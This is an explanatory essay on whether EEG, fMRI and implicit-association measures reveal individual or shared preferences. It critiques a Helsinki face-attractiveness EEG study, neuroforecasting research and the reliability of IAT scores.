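An *event-related potential* is the average change in voltage that follows an event, such as the appearance of a face. The brain's other activity has no fixed timing relative to the faces, so it mostly cancels out when researchers line up the recordings and average them, leaving a series of peaks and troughs. One peak, the P300, begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees something rare that she is looking for. It has an earlier part strongest toward the front of the head and a later part strongest toward the back.

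Davis and colleagues focused on two electrodes on the midline of the scalp, Fz near the front and Pz near the back. The voltage at both was higher after faces the volunteer had selected. The difference at Fz appeared at about 250 milliseconds and peaked at 350. It was close to a yes-or-no response, since faces selected three times did not produce a reliably larger voltage than faces selected once or twice. The difference at Pz began slightly later and was still growing at 500 milliseconds, when the analysis ended. The voltage there was lowest for faces never selected, higher for those selected once or twice, and highest for those selected every time.

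These differences are tiny. Davis and colleagues (2021) report an average of 0.23 microvolts (millionths of a volt) at Fz for faces never selected and 1.22 for faces selected three times.

### Classifying single responses

An average over many recordings doesn't show whether a system could interpret a single one. For each volunteer, the researchers therefore trained a classifier by a standard method called linear discriminant analysis. They described each recording by 480 numbers, the average voltages at 32 electrodes in each of 15 time windows. To separate two classes, the method multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

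score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈₀x₄₈₀.

The weights favour measurements that differ between the classes but vary little within them, and they account for measurements that rise and fall together. Calculating the weights requires estimating more than 100,000 variances and covariances from only about 1,265 usable recordings per person. The researchers therefore used shrinkage, which moves the noisy estimates toward a simpler pattern.

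They measured success by the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. If one recording is drawn at random from each of two classes, such as "liked" and "not liked", the AUC is the probability that the classifier scores the liked one higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike plain accuracy, the AUC can't be raised by always naming the more common class. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width and the classes are equally common, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to about 65% correct answers, and 0.60 to about 57%.

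To test a classifier, the researchers trained it on all but one recording and scored it on the one left out. They did this for every recording, then compared the results with those of classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

The classifiers predicted stated preferences better than chance for 28 of the 31 volunteers. The paper's text gives a mean AUC of 0.70, but a figure caption gives 0.66. The paper also reports means of 0.70 for volunteers who preferred women and 0.64 for those who preferred men, so the overall mean should be a little below 0.70 unless the five people with no preference had responses that were unusually easy to classify.

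### The faces a person never selected

For the central test, the researchers kept only the faces that a volunteer had never selected. They ranked faces by the sum of all the volunteers' ratings and compared the top, middle and bottom thirds. The volunteer's own ratings could not create a difference among these faces, because she had given each a 0.

| Measure | All faces, by the volunteer's own rating | Never-selected faces, by group rank |
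|---|---|---|
| Voltage at Fz | Higher for selected faces | No detectable difference |
| Voltage at Pz | Rises with the rating | Higher for the top and middle thirds than for the bottom third |
| Classifiers better than chance | 28 of 31 people | 13 of 25 people |
| Mean AUC | 0.70 (0.66 in a caption) | 0.60 |

The classifiers in the second test had to separate the top third from the bottom third. The researchers dropped the middle third because its average response did not differ significantly from the top third's. They also excluded six volunteers who had either selected every face at least once or rejected only faces from the bottom third.

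The 13 successes are far more than chance would produce, since only one or two of 25 useless classifiers would pass the usual 5% threshold. But the effect is weak and uneven. The 13 successful classifiers had a mean AUC of 0.66, which implies a mean of only about 0.53 for the other 12.

Davis and colleagues say the cause is not entirely clear and offer two explanations. Volunteers may have found some faces attractive but decided not to select them because of social pressure or bias, as when someone thinks a face is attractive but not her type. Or they may not have been conscious of finding the faces attractive, in which case the EEG may have picked up something else, such as a mismatch between their own taste and what they knew of other people's. The volunteers did not know how anyone else had rated the faces, so they could not have been reacting to their peers' ratings, as people do in experiments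 on peer influence.

The researchers also note that the volunteers were mostly students of European descent, with some of East or South Asian descent. A single ranking assumes that the volunteers share roughly the same ideals of beauty. The researchers suggest that a more varied population might first need to be sorted by cultural background, which could introduce its own biases. They chose faces partly because people judge them quickly, and they expect similar results for other content. But films and songs change over time, so the method of aligning brief responses to still images would not carry over directly.

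### Did the brain contradict the answer?

The experiment showed that, among the faces a person rejected, her brain responds differently to popular and unpopular ones. This is weaker than a contradiction, which would require her brain to respond to a rejected face as it does to faces she likes. The classifiers in the second test learned to tell popular faces from unpopular ones, not liked from disliked. The paper does not report how the first classifiers, trained on each person's own selections, scored the popular faces she had rejected.

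The result at the Fz electrode is evidence against a contradiction. The response there was the closest to a yes-or-no signal, and it did not differ significantly between popular and unpopular rejected faces. This comparison used fewer people and fewer faces, so it could have missed a difference. Still, the result is what we would expect if the volunteers meant what they said.

An honest "no" could produce the effect at Pz, because liking comes in degrees but the volunteers could only select a face or leave it. As a simple model, suppose that Ruth takes part, and that her liking for a face is the sum of a *shared component*, which she has in common with other people, and a private component. She selects a face only if her liking exceeds some threshold. Among the faces she doesn't select, she will still tend to like the popular ones more.

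The following figures are an illustration, not measurements from the experiment. Let h be the share of the variance in her liking that comes from the shared component, and let v be the variance of her liking among unselected faces as a fraction of the variance among all faces. If both components follow bell curves, the correlation between her liking and the shared component among unselected faces is

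√(hv / (1 − h + hv)).

Across all faces v is 1, so the correlation is 0.71 when h is one half. If she selects only faces she likes more than 0.5 standard deviations above average, v falls to 0.49 and the correlation to 0.57. She would then truthfully reject about 37% of the faces in the most popular third. Her average liking for those rejected faces would be close to the middle of her range, while her average liking for rejected faces in the least popular third would be more than 0.8 standard deviations below the middle. A brain response that followed only her own liking would therefore differ between these two sets of rejected faces.

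The same model can predict how large the difference should be. Suppose EEG provides only a noisy reading of Ruth's own liking, which separates selected from unselected faces with an AUC of 0.70. Among unselected faces, the same reading would separate the top third from the bottom third with an AUC of about 0.60, the mean that Davis and colleagues found. Thresholds of 0 and 1 standard deviations give 0.58 and 0.62. The close match is partly luck, because the threshold and the value of h are assumptions and the reported 0.70 covers four rating levels instead of two. But it shows that the effect is no larger than we would expect from honest answers.

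The assumption that half of the variance is shared has some support. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks, and found that private taste accounted for 40% of taste in faces and 75% in abstract art. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* cites earlier work by Hönekopp, in which about half of the stable variation in ratings of faces was shared, though the figure depended heavily on how varied the faces were. The model could be tested by repeating the experiment with abstract paintings. The group effect should be weaker, because with h at a quarter, the correlation among unselected items would be only 0.37.

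### Almost a target

The volunteers had to count attractive faces, which made those faces targets. The P300 responds to targets of all kinds, so the signal at Pz may reflect how close a face came to qualifying as a target.

An experiment unrelated to taste shows how this can happen. In *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance*, Marathe, Ries and colleagues (2015) showed 17 people street scenes, also at two per second, and asked them to press a button whenever they saw a person with a weapon. Some scenes contained an unarmed person instead. Even when participants correctly ignored the unarmed person, the voltage at Pz was higher than for an empty street, though lower than for an armed person. A classifier designed to detect targets mislabelled about 39% of the scenes with unarmed people. These brain responses are not evidence that the participants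 were wrong about who was armed.

*Decoding P300 Variability Using Convolutional Neural Networks* describes this as a general pattern in its review of earlier work. The more a non-target resembles a target, the larger the response to it tends to be. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* offers a possible reason. A positive voltage over the centre and back of the head builds up as evidence for a decision accumulates, even when the person makes no visible response. A popular face that falls just short of Ruth's standard could start this build-up without completing it.

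According to *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, the signal shrinks or even disappears when people fail to notice a faint target, and it builds up less clearly when they confirm that a target is absent. The faces in Helsinki were easy to see, so the finding about faint targets may not apply to them. But nobody has shown directly that a face just below a viewer's threshold produces an intermediate response.

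A larger late response also need not mean liking. In *The Study of Human Preference Based on Integrated Analysis*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 14 students who rated pictures of hats, snacks, pets and other things. A late positive voltage over the centre of the head was larger for both liked and disliked items than for neutral ones. The study is small, and elsewhere the paper reports a weaker response to disliked items, so the result is more a reason for caution than a firm finding. If the Helsinki volunteers had counted unattractive faces instead, the response at Pz might have been strongest for the faces they liked least.

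### Repeated faces in training and testing

The classifiers' scores may also be too high. Each volunteer saw every face six times, and the researchers tested a classifier on one recording at a time after training it on the rest. The training data therefore included up to five other recordings of the same face, with the same label. The classifier could have learned to recognise that person's brain responses to particular faces without detecting anything that popular faces have in common.

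Experiments on other recordings show that this can happen. In *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2024) sorted pictures of objects into five arbitrary categories, each with the same mixture of animals, food, tools and so on. Ten people had seen each picture 80 times in a rapid stream. When the training and test data both included recordings of the same pictures, linear discriminant analysis identified the right category 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Because the categories were arbitrary, the classifier must have learned to identify the individual pictures.

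Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, measured how much this inflates results for real categories. They used recordings from ten people who had seen each of 72 images 72 times, and tested the same trained classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar images. Linear discriminant analysis identified the category of familiar images 39.8% of the time and unfamiliar images 35.4% of the time. Chance was about 17%, so most of the accuracy above chance remained when the images were unfamiliar.

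Six showings per face give a classifier much less to memorise than 72 or 80, so the inflation in Helsinki was probably smaller. But an AUC of 0.60 is only 0.10 above chance, so even a small inflation could matter. The comparison with shuffled labels may not have corrected for it. The paper does not specify how the researchers shuffled the labels. If they shuffled them across individual recordings, the six recordings of a face no longer shared a label, and the shuffled classifiers could not benefit from recognising the face.

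The solution is to hold back all the recordings of a face together, which would require no new data. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting one person's recordings by block or session, because recordings made close together share slow drifts. That would not be enough here, since every face appeared in every block. Leiva and colleagues, one of whom worked on the Helsinki experiment, warn that recordings of the same stimulus can be highly correlated and that the choice of split can change results considerably.

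This problem affects only the classifiers. The difference in average voltage at Pz does not depend on any split between training and test data, so it would remain even if the AUC fell.

### Sex and age

The popular and unpopular faces in the group ranking may differ simply by sex. More than twice as many volunteers preferred women as preferred men. If the researchers ranked all 240 faces in one list, women's faces would tend to be near the top and men's near the bottom. For a man looking for attractive women, the popular faces he rejected would then be mostly female and the unpopular ones mostly male. A classifier could tell the two sets apart by sex alone, and the female faces would also be closer to what he was looking for.

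The paper mentions splitting the participants by gender preference but does not explain how this affected the ranking. Separate rankings for people who prefer women and people who prefer men would not solve the problem, because the first group would still rank most male faces last. The researchers would need to rank male and female faces separately, or use only faces of the sex each participant preferred.

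The six excluded volunteers are a hint that the researchers may have done so. None of them had rejected a face outside the bottom third. If there was a single list of 240 faces, each of them would have selected at least 160 at least once, including 40 or more of each sex. That is possible, especially for people attracted to both sexes, but the six exclusions are easier to believe if the list was shorter.

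Age raises a similar doubt. Davis and colleagues found that the classifiers were less likely to predict a high preference for faces that looked older than 28. They take this as a sign that the results make sense, since people generally prefer younger adults when judging sexual attractiveness. But it also means a classifier could have succeeded by detecting the brain's response to an older face.

The best evidence on this point comes from *Tracking cortical representations of facial attractiveness using time-resolved representational similarity analysis* (Kaiser and Nyga, 2020), which used more careful controls. Kaiser and Nyga recorded EEG from 23 people as they viewed and rated 100 photographs of faces. For every pair of faces, they calculated how much the brain responses differed and checked whether the difference matched the gap in ratings. They did the same for sex, ethnicity and age.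 The EEG reflected all three, and the effect of age was strongest between 500 and 550 milliseconds, close to when the group effect in Helsinki was largest. Attractiveness still predicted the brain responses after they removed the effects of these three traits and of visual features from a face-recognition program.

Visible features therefore might not explain the whole Helsinki result, but the Helsinki researchers did not report similar controls. Kaiser and Nyga also found that a person's own ratings predicted her brain responses after they removed the average ratings of 2,531 other people. EEG can thus carry information about a person's individual taste as well as the taste she shares with others.

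### Filling the gaps with other people's responses

In their 2021 paper, Davis and colleagues tried to predict how attractive each person would find a face without using her brain response to it. The paper reports the same number of volunteers, the same ages and the same number of usable recordings as the later paper, so it appears to use the same data. The team first trained a classifier for each volunteer to estimate her ratings from her brain responses. They then put the estimates into a table with a row for each person and a column for each face, deleted some of the entries, and used collaborative filtering to predict the missing ratings.

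They measured the typical error by the square root of the average squared error, apparently with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lower figures are better:

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.53 |
| Brain classifier, neural network | 0.41 |
| Brain classifier, linear | 0.35 |
| Linear classifier plus nearest neighbours | 0.35 |
| Linear classifier plus matrix factorisation | 0.34 |
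| Neural network plus neural collaborative filtering | 0.29 |

All the methods beat random guessing, but that is a weak baseline. If random guesses have the same mean and spread as the real ratings, their expected squared error is twice the variance of the ratings. Always guessing the mean has a squared error equal to the variance, which would give a typical error of about 0.53/√2, or 0.37. The linear methods are only slightly better than always guessing the mean, which ignores both the person and the face. The neural network classifier on its own is worse, and only the neural network combined with filtering is clearly better.

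A more revealing comparison would be with a program that predicts Ruth's rating of a face from the average of the other 30 volunteers' ratings, without any recording of her brain. The paper does not report that comparison, so we cannot tell how much her own EEG contributed. There are signs that much of the accuracy came from other people's data. Filtering improved on the neural network's predictions for 29 of the 31 volunteers, and it beat random guessing even for the four whose own classifiers had failed. The University of Copenhagen titled its announcement *Computers can now predict our preferences directly from our brain* (2021), but explained in the text that the predictions were based partly on how other participants responded.

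The distinction matters on dating sites, and Davis and colleagues designed the task to resemble the judgements people make there. A site that wanted to predict the average user's choices could do reasonably well by promoting popular faces. But when a user turns down a popular face, the site learns something about her own taste that it couldn't learn from the face's popularity. An EEG reading that mainly reflects the shared component would give the site little reason to show her that person again.

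### An experiment that could settle it

No other laboratory appears to have repeated the group test. Leiva and colleagues add no new data on it, but they describe how the team has also used similar brain responses to guide image-generating programs.

A better test would have Ruth rate every face from 1 to 7 instead of giving a yes or no. Researchers could then compare her brain responses to popular and unpopular faces that she had given the same low rating. They would have to match the faces for sex and apparent age, and make sure that recordings of the same face did not appear in both the training and test data. If the difference at Pz disappeared, it would have reflected degrees of her own liking that a simple "no" concealed. If it remained, her brain would be responding to something about the popular faces that her ratings did not capture. Kaiser and Nyga used a similar scale and have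 made their data public, so researchers could run a first version of the test without recruiting anyone.

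## Brain scans that forecast crowds and change with peer opinion

The Helsinki experiment did not explain why one person's brain response to a face would be related to other people's taste. Brain-scan studies suggest two possible reasons. People's preferences may partly overlap, so one person's response provides some information about what others like. Or a person may learn what her peers like and begin to respond as they do.

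### Forecasting a market from a few dozen people

*Neuroforecasting* uses brain activity in a small group to forecast how a much larger population will behave. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson tested it with two sets of fMRI recordings in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (2025). In the crowdfunding experiment, 37 people in a scanner decided whether to give money to each of 36 documentary films seeking funds on Kickstarter. The researchers then carried out one randomly chosen decision with real money. In the video experiment, 40 people watched 32 YouTube clips about science and animals and could skip each one after a few seconds. The analysis included only 32 people from the first experiment and 33 from the second, because the others had moved their heads too much or had not given full demographic details.

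The "markets" were large online samples. For crowdfunding, 2,956 people saw the film projects in pairs and picked the one they preferred from each. For the videos, 992 people watched the first 15 seconds of each clip and said whether they wanted to keep watching.

The researchers focused on two brain regions. The *nucleus accumbens*, a small structure in the lower part of the striatum, becomes active when people expect something good. The *medial prefrontal cortex*, behind the middle of the forehead, becomes active when people combine several considerations into a judgement. For each film project or video, the researchers averaged all participants' activity in each region over the first four seconds. They checked whether these averages rose and fell with popularity online.

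Accumbens activity forecast popularity in both experiments. The scanned people's own choices did not reliably forecast it in either, though the crowdfunding result was close to statistical significance (p = 0.06). The table gives R², the share of variation in popularity that each set of measurements accounts for.

| Online sample | Scanned people's choices | Their brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
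| Crowdfunding, everyone | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Crowdfunding, quarter most like the scanned people | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Crowdfunding, quarter least like them | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Videos, everyone | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Videos, quarter most like them | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Videos, quarter least like them | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The researchers formed the quarters by calculating how closely each online participant matched the scanned group in age, sex, education and similar traits. In the crowdfunding experiment, the scanned people's choices were a much better guide to people like themselves than to people unlike them, while their brain activity worked about equally well for both. Across the two experiments, demographic match significantly affected forecasts from choices (p = 0.01) but not forecasts from accumbens activity. Genevsky and colleagues conclude that forecasts from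 brain activity depend less on a representative sample than forecasts from behaviour do.

The video experiment adds little support for that conclusion. The scanned people's choices had no predictive value even for the quarter of people most like them, so a poor match could not make the forecasts less accurate.

The table also makes the brain data look slightly more predictive than they are. The brain column combines two regions, while the choice column has a single measurement, and with so few items even a useless extra measurement would raise R² by about 0.03. The online participants were new, but the researchers fitted each equation to the same 36 projects or 32 videos on which they scored it.

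### Shared and private value

Genevsky and colleagues explain their results by dividing the value a person places on an option into two parts:

value to this person = shared value of the option + this person's private value for it.

These correspond to the shared and private components of liking. The researchers pair this equation with a theory of how people make choices. In that theory, a quick emotional reaction comes first, along with activity in the accumbens. The medial prefrontal cortex then combines that reaction with memories, circumstances and longer-term considerations, and the result moves the person to act.

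If quick reactions are similar from person to person and later considerations are more personal, the accumbens should mostly reflect shared value, and the prefrontal cortex should reflect both shared and private value. Prefrontal activity would then help predict a person's own choices, which depend partly on her private value, but it would add noise to a market forecast because other people don't share her particular tastes.

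Averaging ought to remove much of that nuisance. Let h again be the share of the variance in liking that comes from the shared component. If private tastes are independent, the average liking of n people has a correlation with the shared component of

√(nh / (1 + (n − 1)h)).

For 32 people, this is 0.88 even if h is only 0.1. But the scanned people's crowdfunding choices correlated at only about 0.31 with online popularity, so random differences in taste cannot be the main reason their choices predicted it poorly.

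A better explanation, which the researchers also give, is that the people scanned shared tastes that the wider market lacked. Their average age was about 24, and averaging across the group does not remove a preference that most of them held.

The tasks also differed. The scanned people were deciding whether to part with money, while the online participants only picked the better of two projects. This mismatch may have harmed the forecasts based on choices more than those based on brain activity, because the brain measurements came from the first seconds of each presentation, before anyone had to answer.

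### How much one person's scan reveals about the group

If accumbens activity reflects shared value, different people's responses to the same item should resemble one another. Genevsky and colleagues measured this agreement with the intraclass correlation, which was 0.44 for the accumbens in the crowdfunding experiment and 0.41 in the video experiment. For the medial prefrontal cortex, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.20, neither statistically significant. This fits the theory, but by a rough calculation the difference between the regions could be due to chance.

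The figures are also easy to misread as correlations between one person and another. They closely match a formula for something else, the reliability of the whole group's average. If that is what they are, the correlation r between any two people's accumbens responses in the crowdfunding experiment was tiny:

r = 0.441 / (32 − 31 × 0.441) ≈ 0.02.

An average over many people can be fairly reliable even when each person contributes very little. On these figures, the 32-person average would correlate at about 0.66 with whatever the responses had in common, and one person's response at about 0.15. Much of the difference comes from measurement noise, since each person saw each project only once.

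*Health news sharing is reflected in distributed reward-related brain activity* reports a similar figure for individuals. The match between a person's brain activity and a pattern associated with reward explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in how widely *New York Times* readers shared news articles, a correlation of 0.10 to 0.15. One person's brain response can therefore predict the group's preference, but only weakly. Some psychologists make a related claim about implicit bias, which they regard as a property of groups more than of individuals.

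### Good for crowds, poor for individuals

In an earlier crowdfunding study, *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people as they considered 36 Kickstarter projects, then waited several weeks to see which projects the site's users funded. Activity in both the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex helped predict the participants' own choices, but only accumbens activity forecast which projects would succeed on the site.

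The scanned participants' ratings predicted their own choices far better than their brain activity did. Ratings of liking, mood and likely success classified 86.4% of choices correctly, compared with 57.8% for activity in selected brain regions and 50% for guessing. Adding the brain data to the ratings did not improve the predictions. Participants gave these ratings after choosing, so a wish to appear consistent may have raised the 86.4% figure, but the gap is very large.

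For success on Kickstarter, the order reversed. The group's ratings and choices classified 52.9% of projects correctly, and the selected brain regions 59.1%.

The researchers repeated the study with 32 other people and 36 new projects, and forecasts based on the brain regions were again more accurate, at 61.1% to 55.8%. But 22 of the new projects missed their funding goal, so a program that always predicted failure would also have been right 61.1% of the time. The brain result is therefore impressive only if the researchers balanced successes and failures before testing, as they did for individual choices. The 2025 paper appears to reuse the scans from this repetition, so its crowdfunding result does not independently confirm the finding.

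In the original study, the type of picture would have predicted funding well without a brain scan. Kickstarter users funded 83% of the projects illustrated with a face and 17% of those illustrated with a place. Predicting that only the projects with faces would be funded would have been right for 20 of the 24, although nobody knew that rule in advance. The accumbens result held after correcting for the type of picture.

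These results are discouraging for Ruth's streaming service, which already has data on each film's popularity. As with the dating site, a signal that reflects only shared value would not show how Ruth differs from other subscribers. Accumbens activity may also contain some private value, since it predicted individual choices. Researchers could test this by checking whether it predicts how a person's preferences differ from the group average, as Kaiser and Nyga did with EEG and faces.

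### When scans beat surveys

Later research suggests that brain data are most useful for forecasting how consumers will respond to unfamiliar products. *Do fMRI Data Improve Predictions of Product Adoption by Store Managers* (Albuquerque, Tusche and colleagues, 2026) compared scans, surveys and ordinary market data from a large retail chain. The study scanned 44 people, surveyed 1,451 and covered 56 food and drink products in nearly 7,000 German stores, according to the researchers' summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *When Brain Scans Beat Surveys (and When They Don't)*.

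The surveys were better at predicting which products store managers would stock. The most useful survey question was whether customers thought *other people* would buy the product. The scans were better at predicting how well a product would sell once stocked, and improved on market data alone by about 18%. Their advantage was clearest for products that customers considered innovative, whereas people could accurately report their intentions for familiar products.

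A survey of the 44 people who were scanned predicted as well as a survey of 1,451 carefully matched customers. This conflicts with the idea that forecasts from stated preferences fail mainly because the sample is unrepresentative. Combining scans and surveys produced the largest estimated savings. INSEAD Knowledge reports about €225,000 a year from both, compared with about €56,000 from scans alone.

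*Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Cooper, Coronel and colleagues, 2025), the largest analysis so far, pooled 16 fMRI datasets with 572 people and 739 messages such as advertisements, health campaigns and film trailers. Brain activity helped explain how well messages did with large audiences, even after the researchers accounted for the scanned people's own reports, but the advantage was small.

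*Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that activity in brain regions associated with emotion tracked a message's success with large audiences, but not its effect on the people in the scanner. This finding fits the theory of shared value especially well. However, Genevsky and Knutson both contributed to the project, so it partly summarizes the evidence that inspired the theory.

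Researchers also have some freedom to choose where in the brain to look. Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues (2023), in *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, scanned 22 customers of a restaurant chain as they looked at 78 dishes. Activity in one part of the lower striatum correlated at 0.28 with a year's sales. The researchers had picked that spot because it responded to dishes these same customers liked. At two spots taken from earlier research, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.15, neither statistically significant. A model based on the customers' survey answers fitted the sales slightly better than one based on brain activity, and a model with both fitted best.

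Accumbens activity may not be the right signal to use in every market. In *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021) forecast the direction of share prices from the accumbens in one experiment, and turning points from the anterior insula, a region associated with unpleasant anticipation. They forecast turning points from the insula again in a second, preregistered experiment, but their abstract does not report a repeat of the accumbens result.

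In *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, an EEG measure averaged over a focus group correlated at 0.66 with the money entrepreneurs raised, compared with 0.46 for the viewers' own predictions. The reported p-values imply about 14 pitches, too few to show that the EEG measure was really better.

### When peers change the response

In the studies described so far, the people scanned did not know what the market would choose. In conformity experiments, researchers tell people what others think and observe whether their responses change.

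Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011), in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*, asked 14 young men to rate the attractiveness of 180 women's faces from 1 to 7. After most ratings, the computer displayed a number labeled as the average rating from several hundred other young men, which the researchers had invented. The invented average was two or three points higher than the participant's own rating for about 30 faces, two or three points lower for about 30, and the same for about 60. The men saw no peer rating for the remaining 60 or so.

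Half an hour later the men rated all the faces again in an fMRI scanner, without seeing the peer ratings. Among faces that the men had originally rated about equally, ratings rose by an average of 0.10 points for those the peers had supposedly rated higher, and fell by an average of 0.33 points for those the peers had supposedly rated lower. The accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, were also more active for the faces that the peers had supposedly liked more.

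To check that these regions respond to rewards, the researchers had the same men play a game for small sums of money. They then repeated the analysis of the faces using only the areas that had responded to money. The difference was significant in the orbitofrontal cortex (p = 0.02) and the right accumbens (p = 0.04), but not in the left accumbens (p = 0.16).

Social psychologists distinguish *private acceptance*, in which a person comes to share the group's opinion, from *public compliance*, in which she only goes along with it. Anonymous answers do not reliably separate the two. Zaki and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 100 experiments in which people conformed just as much in private as in public. They argue that brain activity can separate them better, because a man may feel pressure to report a higher number, but they see no clear way for that pressure to increase activity in regions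 that represent value. They therefore conclude that the men had privately accepted the opinions.

### Does a changed signal show a changed mind?

This conclusion depends on reverse inference, which the money game only partly supports. The game showed that these regions respond to reward in these men, but not that they respond only to reward. Cao and Reimann point out that apparent reward activity can also accompany memories of one's own life or thoughts about what other people are thinking. A man who remembered that others admired a face might find it more exciting, even if it looked no better to him. The evidence is also thin, with 14 participants and p-values close to the usual threshold. However, the researchers' main search of the whole brain corrected for multiple tests and pointed to the same regions.

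An experiment on music shows that people can respond to agreement without adopting the opinion. Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues (2010), in *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, asked 28 people to list 20 songs they wanted but did not own. In the scanner, each person chose between one of these songs and an unfamiliar one, and saw which song each of two "expert" reviewers preferred. The person then received a token for one of the two songs, chosen at random. The researchers bought each person the ten songs with the most tokens.

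The lower striatum was more active when both reviewers agreed with the participant than when both disagreed. This was true even among seven people whose liking for songs fell as the reviews improved. Activity in a reward region alone therefore doesn't show that a person has accepted an opinion. She may enjoy having her taste confirmed, or pay more attention to a song when experts praise it.

The researchers also examined the brain's response to receiving a token, which is a better test of how much someone values the song. Across the whole group, the reviews had no detectable effect on this response. An effect appeared only when the researchers accounted for how far each person's ratings had moved. In people who moved toward the reviewers, the response to a song changed in the same direction as the reviews, and in those who moved away it tended to change in the opposite direction. Campbell-Meiklejohn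 and colleagues take this as clear evidence that social influence reaches basic value signals. The result suggests that the changed ratings were more than politeness, but it also shows that brain activity followed each person's own reaction to the reviews, which was sometimes to disagree.

In the earlier music study that found signs of anxiety, activity in reward regions did not change with the ratings. Zaki and colleagues suggest that the listeners, who were adolescents, were merely complying, perhaps because they rated each song again within seconds of learning how popular it was. But Zaki and colleagues also note that liking for faces, unlike liking for songs, is known to show up in these regions. If scans of these regions cannot reliably detect liking for a song, the lack of change is poor evidence that the listeners were merely complying.

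The persistence of the effects is more convincing evidence of private acceptance. Stallen and Sanfey (2015), in *The neuroscience of social conformity*, describe a study in which other people's opinions still affected ratings of faces three days later. In another, participants heard false recollections of a documentary they had watched. A week later, the researchers told them that these recollections had been random, but many participants still repeated the errors. Social pressure cannot easily explain this, since they no longer had a reason to conform. That study concerned memory, though, and a person's memory of a fact may be easier to change than their dislike of a song.

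### Where people never see their peers' ratings

The Helsinki volunteers never saw one another's ratings, and they could not have heard opinions about computer-generated faces elsewhere, so the kind of influence that Zaki and colleagues studied cannot explain the group effect. Shared value can explain it, because people whose tastes partly overlap will have related responses even if they never communicate.

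Social influence could still have helped create that common taste, because the volunteers may have learned similar standards of beauty from the same films, advertisements and friends long before the experiment. The equation for shared and private value does not distinguish a preference people were born with from one they picked up together.

The fMRI results also do not show that the Helsinki team measured the same signal, because EEG hardly detects activity in a structure as deep as the accumbens.

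On a streaming service, both mechanisms could operate at once. If Ruth sees a message that a film is popular with her friends before she watches it, her brain response may partly reflect the message. The service could measure this by hiding the message for a random half of new films and comparing her responses with and without it. A difference would show that the message affects her, but not whether she likes the films more or is only responding to her friends' approval.

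## Implicit attitude tests and predictions of enjoyment

Psychologists have also tried to measure people's implicit preferences by timing their key presses instead of recording their brain activity. Most of this research concerns attitudes to social groups, especially racial groups, rather than films or music. But it raises the same problem as Ruth's headband, because a preference inferred from someone's reactions may be their own or that of the people around them.

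### How the Implicit Association Test works

The *Implicit Association Test*, or IAT, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, measures how quickly people sort words and pictures. In the version about race, faces of Black and White people and pleasant and unpleasant words appear on a screen one at a time. The person sorts each of them by pressing a left or a right key. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, describe the usual seven blocks, which might run as follows:

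| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 and 4 | 20 and 40 | White faces and pleasant words | Black faces and unpleasant words |
| 5 | 20 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 and 7 | 20 and 40 | Black faces and pleasant words | White faces and unpleasant words |

Other participants, chosen at random, get the two pairings in the opposite order. Someone who associates White people with pleasant things should find blocks 3 and 4 easier than blocks 6 and 7. In simplified form, her score is

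D = (average time in blocks 6 and 7 − average time in blocks 3 and 4) / standard deviation of her times.

If she averages 850 milliseconds in the harder blocks and 750 in the easier ones, with a standard deviation of 250, her score is 0.40. Scores can range from −2 to 2. Project Implicit, the website where many people take the test, used to put the thresholds for weak, moderate and strong bias at 0.15, 0.35 and 0.65.

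### How much one score reveals

Cummins and Hussey checked whether a single test is precise enough for such labels, using 6,902 IATs about race, politics and self-esteem. They repeatedly drew random samples from each person's responses and recalculated the score. On the race test, the 95% range around a score of 0.35 ran from 0.02 (almost no bias) to 0.68 (strong bias). Around a score of zero, it ran from −0.38 to 0.38. The IAT was still the most precise of the six implicit tests they compared. Project Implicit has since changed its feedback.

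Those ranges cover only the noise within one sitting, but scores also change between sittings. Replication Index's *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020), a critical blog post, cites a correlation of 0.4 between tests taken within a few hours and 0.22 to 0.30 between tests taken days apart.

Researchers disagree about why people's scores change over time. Payne and Vuletich (2018) argue that the associations themselves fluctuate, because even tests that give consistent results within a sitting give different results weeks later. Chequer and Quinn (2021), in *More Error than Implicit Attitude*, think the test explains more of the change. They attribute over 50% of the variation in scores to random error, about 30% to the format of the test, and less than 20% to lasting differences between people. Consistency within a sitting might partly reflect how a person handles the task that day.

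A test can also detect an effect in most people without ranking them consistently. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Personal and the Social* (Rivers, Rees and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment on how one word speeds up recognition of a related word. Under the strictest conditions, 81% of participants showed the effect, but the correlation between their results on two occasions was −0.06.

### Scores and behaviour

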